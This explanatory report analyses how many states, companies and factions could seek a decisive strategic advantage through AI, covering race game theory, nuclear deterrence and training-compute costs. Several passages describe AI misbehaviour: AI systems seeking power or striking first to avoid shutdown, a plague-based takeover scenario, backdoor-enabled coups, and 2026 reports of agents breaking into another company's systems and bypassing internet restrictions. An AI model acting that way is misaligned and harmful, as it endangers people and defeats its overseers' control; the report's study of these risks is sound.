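# How many actors could pursue a decisive strategic advantage through AI, and what barriers to entry limit them

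## What is a decisive strategic advantage, and why does the number of contenders matter?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead over everyone else so large that its holder could take control of the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which considers what might happen if one group built a machine far more intelligent than any human before anyone else did. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) summary of the relevant chapter for an online reading group, gives his definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". The other advantages include money, territory, soldiers and allies.

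*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) contrasts a future of many comparable AIs with one in which a single system ends up in charge, which the essay says most discussion of AI assumed until recently. That assumption still has serious supporters. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that whoever first builds AI far beyond human ability will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Its supporters expect AI to take over AI research, so that a small lead grows, and to design weapons that could disarm an opponent cheaply. The same survey describes a "replacement doctrine", whose supporters expect AI to do much of the work people do now without letting any one state overpower the others. If they are right, nobody can gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI, however many firms build it.

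In this report, a project is any organised group building advanced AI, such as a company team, a state laboratory or a coalition. The project with the most capable AI at a given time is the front-runner, and those behind it are followers. A contender is a project or state that seeks a decisive advantage and has a realistic chance of reaching one.

### Being ahead, being able to dominate, choosing to dominate

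A project is ahead when its AI is better than anyone else's, but that lead may be only a few months on a set of tests, and domination takes much more. Katja Grace points out that an AI's copies could together outperform all of humanity and still give nobody a decisive advantage, because many different customers might each run copies for their own ends.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissenting note to Grace's summary, argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a better technique still tends to do research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. By the same reasoning, a team with a hundred billion dollars would need a hundredfold rise. A reader objected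 in the comments that a project need not outproduce the world, because it might be enough to outmatch the armies of the northern hemisphere or to steal faster than the world economy grows. Christiano replied that others would more likely use force to seize the assets of a firm that had grown too rich. If AI mainly raises output, the rest of the world is protected by its size, but an edge in weapons or hacking could be decisive at a much smaller margin.

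The threshold for a decisive strategic advantage also changes over time. According to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and domination may require the ability to withstand every attack as well as the power to destroy.

An actor that could dominate may still choose not to. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, a blog post on the history of the idea, recounts that from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Several senior officers argued for a preventive war, but Eisenhower was unwilling to accept the number of deaths. It is doubtful that such a war would have given the United States control of the world. One commenter under Grace's summary noted that the Soviet Union had already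 recovered from losing much of its army and most of its industry in 1941–42.

The blog post would include willingness to use the advantage in the definition, because a weapon its owner would never use gives no real advantage. Bostrom separates ability from willingness, and there is good reason to follow him, since a government's intentions can change with an election or a coup while its capabilities stay the same. He also thought that an AI with a decisive advantage would be more likely to use it than a human group, partly because human leaders are reluctant to take gambles that might destroy them.

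### One power at the top, or several

An actor that fully used a decisive strategic advantage could create a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, but so would a democratic world republic or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. A singleton could therefore arise by agreement, without anyone first holding a decisive advantage. In a multipolar world, such as today's system of states, several powers of comparable strength remain and none can overrule the rest.

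Bostrom saw advantages in both a singleton and a world of independent powers. A singleton could end arms races and solve other problems that independent powers may be unable to solve. But if it turned bad, there would be no neighbouring state to overtake it, take in its emigrants or offer an example of something better. He thought it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. Better surveillance would make one easier to establish, he argued, though wider use of cryptography might make some kinds harder.

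### Takeoff, discontinuity and intelligence explosion

Whether a lead could ever grow to that size depends heavily on the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* contrasts a fast takeoff of hours to weeks with a slow one of months to years, in which several projects may take off at the same time without any getting far ahead of the others.

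A discontinuity is a single advance that puts progress well above its earlier trend. Its size is the number of years the earlier trend would have taken to make the same progress. If better ferries shorten the crossing to an island by one minute a year, and then a new bridge shortens it by forty minutes, the bridge is a forty-year discontinuity.

An intelligence explosion is accelerating progress that occurs because AI improves AI. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than people would also be better at designing intelligent machines, and that the cycle could repeat until machines left humans far behind. Money in a savings account with a fixed 5 per cent interest rate doubles about every fourteen years. If the bank raised the rate every time the balance doubled, each doubling would take less time than the last. Katja Grace asked her readers why intelligence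 should be expected to grow like the account with the rising rate when financial investment grows like the one with the fixed rate. One reader answered that improving one's own mind is an entirely new field of investment, and that modern economic growth would itself look explosive to someone from a premodern society. This answer makes an explosion plausible but doesn't show that the feedback would be strong enough to produce one.

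Progress can be fast without being discontinuous. If an infection doubles every three days, a hundred cases grow smoothly to about a hundred thousand in a month. The difference matters to rivals because a discontinuity can come from a project that nobody was watching, whereas steep but smooth growth shows up in earlier figures, and followers may be growing along the same curve. That alone does not make them safe. In the example, a town one month behind its neighbour has a thousandth as many cases, and Bostrom's argument about lags between projects relies on a similar gap.

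### What keeps newcomers out

The number of projects that take part depends partly on economics. A barrier to entry is a cost or obstacle that newcomers must overcome and that keeps some would-be competitors out. In *Barriers to New Competition* (1956), the American economist Joe Bain traced such barriers to three main sources. The first is economies of scale. When the cost of each unit falls as output rises, a newcomer must either start large or pay more per unit than established firms. The second is absolute cost advantage, where an established firm has lower costs at every size because it holds, for example, a patent, the richest ore or the most experienced staff. The third is product differentiation, where customers are attached to products they know and a newcomer can win them over only by charging less or spending more on persuasion.

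A fixed cost is money a firm must spend before a product exists, regardless of how much people then use it. High fixed costs limit the number of competitors. Suppose the sellers in a market together earn $12 billion a year after running costs and divide it equally, but each must also spend $3 billion a year on development. Four firms would break even, and a fifth would leave all of them with a loss. If development cost each firm $6 billion a year, only two could break even, and the real number might be lower because price competition would reduce the $12 billion. AI developers face such a fixed cost in the training run, the long computation that produces a model.

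Secrecy raises the barrier further. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, considers a world in which every developer must make all the relevant discoveries in-house. A group's chance of winning would then rise more than in proportion to its size, unless the successful design proved extremely simple. With open publication, a small group might supply the one missing idea, so a group's chance would rise only roughly in proportion to its size.

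Bain was writing about firms that need a profit, but a contender for world power may not need one. A government can run a laboratory at a loss for decades. It also needs no loyal customers, so product differentiation hardly hinders it. A shortage of computer chips, electricity or skilled people would still hinder it.

### Four different counts

The number of actors can therefore mean at least four things: how many want a decisive advantage, how many can build AI at the frontier (the highest capability any developer has reached at the time), how many are in the lead or close behind at the critical moment, or how many could turn a lead into power over others. The figures below are invented, and each row includes only actors from the row above.

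| Who belongs in the count | Invented number |
|---|---|
| Actors that want a decisive advantage | 50 |
| Those that can also build frontier AI | 9 |
| Those that are also in front or close behind at the critical time | 4 |
| Those that could also turn a lead into power | 2 |

The count has fallen from fifty to two, so a writer who says "dozens" and another who says "a couple" may agree on the facts. The third row's count depends especially on how "close" is defined. It might fall from four to one if a follower must be within a month of the front-runner, or rise to seven if being within a year is enough.

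The filter can also mislead. Suppose that three more developers can build frontier AI but don't want to dominate anyone. The table leaves them out, yet their models matter because a government could seize one or a thief could copy it. Bostrom's book distinguishes the group that works on a project from the group that controls it, and control can change hands quickly. Amadori and colleagues describe possible "snap coups", in which, for instance, an engineer or an outside hacker bypasses the existing political and military authorities by planting a backdoor in a very powerful AI system. People who built nothing and were never listed as contenders could end up in the table's last row.

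### Rivals as a check and as a spur

The more strong rivals there are, the harder it is for any one of them to dominate. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding the AI company OpenAI, arguing that if everyone has powerful AI, no small group can use it to overpower the rest. Bostrom doubts a related hope, that other AIs of similar strength would restrain one that had escaped its makers' control. The AIs might share a design and therefore a flaw, and nothing guarantees that the others would act in humanity's interest. He observes that competition among modern humans did little to help the other hominid species that once lived alongside them.

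Rivals also give the front-runner a reason to rush. In one of Bostrom's examples, a method of keeping an AI under control takes six months of extra work after the rest of the system is complete. A front-runner with a year's lead could do that work and still be first, but one with a month's lead would have to give up first place to do it. The more followers there are, the more likely it is that at least one would go ahead without the safeguard.

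*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this worry mathematically. As EA Forum's *AI race* explains, each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and the probability of disaster is 1 − *s*. In the harshest case, teams know one another's capabilities and regard losing as no better than disaster. The second-best team then has no reason to choose any safety, and the front-runner can choose only as much as its lead in capability allows. A lead of 0.4 leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.1 leaves 90 per cent. The model draws capabilities at random from an even spread between 0 and μ, so the average gap between the best and second-best of *n* teams is μ/(*n* + 1), which is a third of the range with two teams and an eleventh with ten. More generally, the paper concludes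 only that extra teams and extra enmity can increase the danger, especially if taking risks counts for more than skill.

The teams' beliefs about one another also matter. In the related model of *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, rivals compete less when they discover that they are far apart, but may cut corners on safety to win when they discover that they are close. A newcomer far behind may therefore have little effect on how carefully the front-runner works, provided the front-runner knows how large its lead is.

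## Who would seek a decisive advantage, and who could use one?

A leading project gains a decisive strategic advantage only if it is able to and someone chooses to pursue one. Its ability depends on the size of its lead, the money and weapons available to it, and whether governments or rival AIs stop it first. The project's people may direct an obedient AI to pursue the advantage, or an AI may seek power for its own reasons.

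### What the candidates want

Governments rarely say they want to rule the world, but fear of a rival may be enough to make them seek a decisive advantage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states build up their strength because no higher authority protects them, rather than from a desire to dominate. Such a state would be content if nobody had a decisive advantage. But if it expects a rival to get one, its safest course may be to get one first, and it then does much the same things as a state that wants conquest.

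*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the United States and its allies as best placed to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task, and says that China may be able to compete. It quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calling on a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". Amodei's stated aim is to protect democracy, but China's military would have to plan for that superiority whatever its purpose.

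Companies have more ordinary reasons to want the best AI. Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. A company in that position might control a market without having any military power. Some companies aim for superintelligence itself. The start-up Safe Superintelligence names it as its only product, and Meta has set up a laboratory to pursue it. A founder may want to build it for profit, for the science, or out of fear that a less careful competitor will build it first.

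Factions inside a state or company may want power over their own side more than over foreigners. Katzke and Futerman point out that an AI able to defeat the armies of other great powers would give the few people who control it the same edge over their fellow citizens, making a coup far more likely to succeed. A ruler might want such an AI simply to stay in office, since robotic soldiers and police that obey one person don't mutiny. A faction that seized control of a leading country this way would also inherit that country's lead over everyone else.

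An AI trained for a harmless purpose might still seek power as a means, even without human-like ambition, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off. Researchers disagree about how strongly future systems will behave like this. Like a state, an AI could be driven by conquest or by fear. It might want the world's resources, or it might expect its makers to shut it down and so act before it was ready.

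### How both sides can race when neither wants to

Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and restraint as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to cooperate but only if the other does too. In their example, two states each get 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
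| **A races** | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If A is sure that B will hold back, A should hold back too, because it gets 10 instead of the 2 it would get by racing. If A is sure that B will race, A should race, because it gets 1 instead of 0. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable. In mutual racing, the worse outcome, each state races only because it expects the other to.

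How much A must trust B before holding back depends on the payoff from racing alone. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine. Now suppose that racing alone is worth 9 points instead of 2, because the winner would enjoy its supremacy and thinks it can keep the AI under control. Both states still prefer mutual restraint, but A now needs to be more than 50 per cent confident that B will hold back. If racing alone were worth more than 10, A would race even if it were certain that B would hold back. The situation would then be a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does.

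In a second example from the same paper, the United States believes it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build it if the United States holds back. It regards a Chinese victory as no better than an AI that nobody controls, so racing looks half as dangerous as restraint. If the estimate for China fell to 5 per cent, restraint would look safer. The United States in this example races out of fear, without any desire for conquest, and officials in Beijing could make the same calculation about Washington.

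Simulations have produced a similar pattern. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as the American and Chinese governments and as large technology firms. The firms usually sided with their home governments, and players who were about to lose often used military force to stop the winners from deploying their AI. Cooperation was hard to secure even when players had signed agreements, because deception was common. The three facilitators came to think that good outcomes often required each government to guarantee the other's independence, which is more consistent with fear than greed as the motive. However, these are the facilitators' recollections, and the game makes its players rivals from the start.

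### The case for racing, and two replies

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing to build superintelligence in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to supply billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had weapons some twenty to thirty years more advanced. The coalition won the ground war in a hundred hours and lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved itself very quickly.

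Like Bostrom, he argues that a large lead is good for safety because it leaves time for extra work on control. He dismisses a treaty because a state that broke it might gain a permanent advantage before anyone could respond. He concludes that the United States and its allies should get well ahead before offering China a settlement.

*The Manhattan Trap* accepts the premise that superintelligence would be decisive and argues that this makes racing to build it self-defeating. If an American project would leave China defenceless, China has a strong reason to attack it before it is finished. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid such an attack. China might not understand the stakes, but then there would be no Chinese project to race against. The United States might keep its progress secret, which is unlikely given the data centres and electricity involved. Or China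 might hold off because it thought it could win, but then the race would be close and leave no margin for safety. Espionage could also let a rival keep up, and preventing it would give the rival more reason to use force.

Katzke and Futerman argue that two other dangers would remain even if the United States won the race without a war. An AI that could defeat every army would be the most dangerous kind to lose control of, and the rapid progress that makes a decisive lead plausible leaves little time to learn how to control it. If the AI did stay under control, the few people controlling it could overpower American democracy, which the race was supposed to protect.

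In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also doubt that winning the race would bring a decisive advantage. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the best humans at every mental task.) If AI advanced through numbered levels, a country at level 30 might be able to overpower one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A decisive advantage would then require a long lead, and followers can shorten a lead by stealing the model or sabotaging the project. An intelligence explosion might create a long lead, but it would also make it more likely that no human group controlled the result.

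Their numerical case is weaker than their verbal one. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 points to each side, racing alone 4, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0. They then cut mutual racing to 1 because of the dangers of a race, and racing alone to 3 because of their doubts about the prize. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice. But with those numbers, if a state's rival holds back, the state does equally well by racing or holding back, and if its rival races, it does one point better by racing. A government with the slightest doubt that its rival would hold back would still race. The argument works only if racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint, as it is in Katzke and Futerman's table.

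Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say their numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, and they put more weight on the claim that a state which holds back makes its rival less likely to race. In 2025, they saw little sign that a race had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers moved freely between countries, and firms were giving away many advanced models. They cite research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither public statements nor known investments supported the view that China was racing to AGI. This kind of research would not detect secret programmes, but the finding is a reason not to treat a Chinese race as certain.

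Aschenbrenner and his critics both think a close race is dangerous. They disagree about whether the United States could gain a comfortable lead without provoking an attack, and about whether it could verify a promise of restraint. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because a superintelligence project would need conspicuous facilities. Those facilities also make the secret lead that Aschenbrenner wants harder to keep.

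### Holding back, and holding others back

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave several reasons why he thought a human group would be less likely than an AI to use a decisive advantage. People tend to value extra resources less as they gain more, so the rulers of a rich country would benefit less from gaining a second one than they would suffer from losing the first. People also follow rules and habits instead of always pursuing the largest gain. They may be unsure whether they have an advantage, or unable to agree on what to do with it, and a takeover would have drawbacks of its own. An AI might seek resources without limit and not need anyone else's agreement to act.

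Some of these restraints would weaken even with humans in charge. In the past, a leader who wanted to seize power needed thousands of officers and officials to cooperate, and any of them could refuse. Obedient machines would remove most of that obstacle. Bostrom's reasons are therefore more reassuring about a government with working courts and a large human army than about a small faction with an automated army.

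Rivals may also act before a project succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that any state making an open bid for a monopoly on superintelligence should expect others to sabotage it. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. A rival might begin by spying on the project, then bribe an insider to corrupt the training data, and later launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply. If all that failed, it could fire missiles. Burying the data centre would add several years to construction and leave it open to sabotage in the meantime. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the great powers are already in this situation and need only recognise it.

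If they are right, the number of states that want a decisive advantage matters much less, because several of the others could stop any one of them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise a serious objection. Sabotage works best against a large, visible data centre, but AI also improves through better algorithms and chips, which are spread across many places. As those improve, a project might eventually not need a giant data centre. And if developers learned to defend themselves against hackers and spies, rivals could sabotage a data centre only with missiles. A state that wrongly believed its rival was about to succeed might then start a war by striking a data centre used for ordinary commercial work, such as running customer-service software.

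The analogy with nuclear weapons also fails on timing. Nuclear deterrence works because a country can retaliate after an attack, but sabotage must come before the AI is finished, so the saboteur has to know roughly when that will be. Sabotage would probably slow an open bid for dominance, but it seems much less reliable against a secret one.

### Who could turn a lead into power

Until robot factories can build weapons quickly, a state with factories and an army can make more of a given lead in AI than a state or company without them. An AI that was brilliant at choosing nuclear targets might change the balance between two countries with thousands of missiles, but it would be useless to a firm with none. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw on the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied how earlier technologies such as electricity affected military power. On this view,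 a country's strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and progress in robotics may be too slow for AI to build them quickly. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to remove this limit.

The strongest limit on what such a state could do may be other countries' nuclear weapons. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in November 2025, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued that no AI lead can bring complete dominance over a country that could still strike back after an attack. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot force Russia to give way on matters Russia considers vital. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish between AI that gives a state weapons to subdue its enemies without affecting their nuclear forces and AI that neutralizes those forces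 as well. Only the second would give the state a strategic monopoly.

There are three ways to neutralize a nuclear force: destroy all of it at once, cut communications between its leaders and their weapons, or shoot down the missiles after launch. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could do this with better sensors, swarms of tiny drones and thousands of interceptors for every missile. Winter-Levy points to physical obstacles, especially at sea. Water blocks radar, the ocean covers tens of millions of square miles, and submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

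An attacker would need to find every submarine at the same moment, and small chances of failure add up. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all ten is only about 60 per cent. Even at 99 per cent per submarine, there is about a one-in-ten chance that at least one survives to fire back. The attacker could not test the system on the real target beforehand. The defender can also respond cheaply, with decoys, camouflage netting or faster missile trucks.

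Speed is the main uncertainty in this argument. Winter-Levy accepts that a state could become vulnerable if AI advanced faster than its forces could adapt. A state might not notice a sudden improvement in how its rival analysed existing satellite pictures, though it would easily notice a network of new underwater sensors. So nuclear weapons probably rule out domination by an actor with a modest lead, but they give less protection against an actor that gains a very large lead within months.

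Winning a war doesn't guarantee control either. The United States had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and failed to impose its will in both. Aschenbrenner's own example doesn't show that victory brings control, because the coalition that crushed Iraq's army in 1991 did not try to govern Iraq. Automated police might make occupation easier, but a country could lead the world in superintelligence for some time before it had them.

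### Coalitions of followers

Followers might also combine against the leader. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, disputes the view that if takeoff is gradual, other projects will always be only slightly behind the leader and can together offset its advantage. Suppose the leader's strength is 10 and three followers have strengths of 8, 7 and 5. Any two of the followers would then be stronger than the leader. Adding strengths this way works for factories and soldiers, but it may not work for skill, since ten average chess players working together can still lose to a champion.

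Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, doubts that such coalitions would hold. A group large enough to match the leader would contain many people who might leak or sell its discoveries, so the leader could use the coalition's work as well as its own. To prevent this, the coalition would have to concentrate its secrets in a few hands. He also notes that the second- to tenth-strongest countries could gang up on the strongest at any time but seldom do. He expects two or three blocs of nearly equal strength instead.

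Paul Christiano asked why spying should mainly benefit the leader. Firms already keep secrets while selling to one another, and a leader that refused to sell its technology would have less money for research than rivals that traded. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later withdrew a key argument of his 2019 post as flawed, but he did not give up the broader question. A coalition seems most likely to succeed when its members already trust one another. In the simulation games, alliances formed mostly along national lines, usually producing two hostile blocs rather than one league against the leader. A bloc formed for protection could itself become a contender.

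### A company or a state?

Christiano and Kokotajlo agree more about governments than about companies. Christiano accepts that a major power could pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily, and that this could take less time as growth speeds up. He does not think a company could do the same, because it would need a large share of the world's spending to have more computing power than everyone else combined, and by then it would look more like a coalition of states than a private project.

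Kokotajlo also thinks a decisive advantage is much more likely if a state is involved. A company that keeps its best technology to itself loses the income from selling it, but a government can tax a booming AI industry and spend the money on a secret project. He does not believe a company could take over the world through sales alone, however good its products. Governments would nationalise it, tax it heavily or copy its products long before then.

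One argument for still worrying about companies is that a small group can capture a large institution without outgrowing it. Hitler gained control of Germany mostly through its political system, without needing to own half of its economy. Napoleon built up his Grande Armée while he was taking over Europe, not beforehand. Investors with little money of their own have bought large corporations on credit. An AI company whose systems ran much of a government might have similar opportunities, particularly if those systems were very persuasive.

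The historical cases show that capturing a government is possible. They are weak evidence of how often it works, because most failed plotters are forgotten and the successful ones depended on human followers and weak institutions. Still, they undermine the idea that a company's size determines whether it could be a contender. A company would probably lose if it acted openly against its own government, but a company or a few of its staff might succeed by acting through a government. An outside observer would then count the state as the contender.

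### Harm without domination

Doing terrible damage takes less capability than ruling the world. In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, Kaj Sotala asks which skills an AI would need to take over, instead of assuming that it must surpass people at everything. If attack is easier than defence, a small edge in one field could be enough. He imagines an AI that is better at designing plagues than humanity is at stopping them, but only moderately good at production and logistics. It releases the plagues, then uses legally bought drone factories to take over what is left.

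Such an AI would need to keep itself running afterwards. If it depends on power stations with human staff, killing the staff would cut off its own power. Sotala notes that an AI's goals partly determine how capable it has to be, because an AI that cares nothing for people can use cruder methods than one that must keep them alive. Sotala also notes that an AI that expects humans to destroy it may attack even if it isn't sure it can rebuild, because waiting looks worse.

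An actor that cannot dominate the world can therefore still be able to wreck much of it. A failed attempt at takeover could kill as many people as a successful one. So could a desperate government that uses its weapons when it sees a rival pulling ahead. Surviving nuclear forces do much to prevent domination, but a losing side could also use them to cause a catastrophe.

### What companies and governments did in 2026

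Events in 2026 give some evidence of what these actors want. In September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. ANI (2026) reports in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Anthropic left slowing down to joint action, and slowing down could reduce a company's lead much more than admitting outside evaluators would.

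Its formal policy had already moved the same way. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that in February the company dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A player in a trust dilemma behaves this way when it does not expect the others to hold back.

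OpenAI, on the other hand, did pause some of its work unilaterally. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, reported that the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test in July. The Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, reported a wider pause in September after an agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*.

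These decisions delayed a leading developer, so OpenAI does not put speed above everything. But each followed an incident or a worrying test result in its own systems, and OpenAI intended to resume training once it had better safeguards. The pauses are evidence that OpenAI fears losing control of its AI, but they are little evidence of whether it would give up first place permanently, and no evidence of what it would do with a decisive advantage.

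The American government sent mixed signals. President Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News (2026) in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*. Days earlier, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the Trump administration had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on superintelligence. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reported that the next exchange was due by November. In early October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo (2026) in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*.

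Refusing to slow down could reflect a plan for supremacy, but it could also reflect fear of China or a simple wish for economic growth. The dialogue shows more clearly what is still missing. A channel for incidents can stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, and may prevent a war that neither wants, but it doesn't let either side check whether the other is holding back. In the payoff table, each side's choice depends on whether it believes the other is holding back.

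## What does it take to build AI at the frontier?

An actor that wants a decisive advantage must build frontier AI or gain control of a project that can. The main cost is computing power (compute), which depends on chips, electricity and capital. A newcomer also needs skilled staff, data and know-how, and it may need permission from a government that regards it as a rival.

### Training runs

Developers train a large model by running thousands of specialised chips together for weeks or months. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of each run as its electricity plus its share of the equipment's depreciation. The most expensive publicly announced runs at the time were OpenAI's GPT-4, at $40 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra, at $30 million. The cost of training a model that ranked in the top ten for training compute at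 its release had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, cite a faster rate of 3.5-fold a year since 2020 and expect single runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The newest figures, in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, suggest a slower rise. They come from a database kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI. After inflation, the cost of the most expensive run to date rose about tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, roughly doubling each year. Estimates for individual models are rough, so the slowdown may not be real.

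Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier training runs has also grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also finds that runs longer than about nine months are probably not worthwhile, because a run that started later could use better chips and methods. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027. After that, they can add compute only by using more or better chips, and a developer with few chips can no longer compensate by training for longer.

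### Experiments and AI researchers

The final training run is a small part of the cost of developing a frontier model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, including about $500 million on the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for trial runs, synthetic training data, basic research and models that were never released.

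Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Over roughly a year, MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute and Z.ai spent $216 million. Final training runs accounted for about 23 per cent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12 per cent at Z.ai, compared with about 10 per cent at OpenAI.

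A follower should be able to skip some experiments because it can see which ideas worked for the leader, so final runs should take a larger share of its budget. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai does not, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent without its Hailuo models. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

The need for compute would grow again if AI systems took over much of the research. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million frontier AI agents at once. A project with a tenth of that memory could run at least three million agents, while a start-up with a hundred-thousandth of it could run between 330 and 1,710. Today a small team can partly make up for a lack of chips with cleverer research, but that would become much harder if AI agents running on those chips did the research.

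### Three budgets, three years ahead

GPT-4 cost $40 million to train, and costs have risen tenfold since, so suppose the most expensive training run of 2026 costs $400 million. If costs grow 2.4-fold a year, the equivalent run in 2029 will cost about $5.5 billion ($400 million × 2.4³). It would cost about $17 billion if costs grow 3.5-fold a year, and $3.2 billion if they only double.

The table compares the middle figure with three yearly budgets. The start-up has Z.ai's research compute budget. The mid-sized state is hypothetical, with a national income of $600 billion, and spends 0.5% of that on AI. The technology firm's budget is based on Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), which put the AI capital spending of the "hyperscalers", the firms that run the largest data centres, at nearly $700 billion for the year. Split equally among five firms, that is about $140 billion each.

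| Actor | Yearly budget | Top training runs it could buy in 2026 | Top training runs it could buy in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $0.2 billion | half of one | a twenty-fifth of one |
| Mid-sized state | $3 billion | seven | half of one |
| Large technology firm | $140 billion | 350 | 25 |

By 2029 the state is in the same position as the start-up in 2026. If final training runs still take only a tenth of research compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, a frontier developer would need about $55 billion a year for research alone. The state could pay for about a twentieth of that, and the technology firm would have to divert two-fifths of its capital spending to cover it all.

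These comparisons are rough, because capital spending buys equipment that lasts for years, whereas the cost of a training run includes only the share of the equipment's useful life that the run uses up. The table also keeps each budget fixed, while successful companies' budgets grow. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, only about twice Z.ai's research budget, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. A newcomer can therefore start with a small budget, but to catch up, that budget must grow faster than those of frontier companies for several years.

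### Cheaper AI and the moving frontier

A common objection is that AI keeps getting cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research showing that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, the compute needed falls 23-fold in three years. A model like GPT-4, which cost $40 million to train, would then cost less than $2 million, even without better chips.

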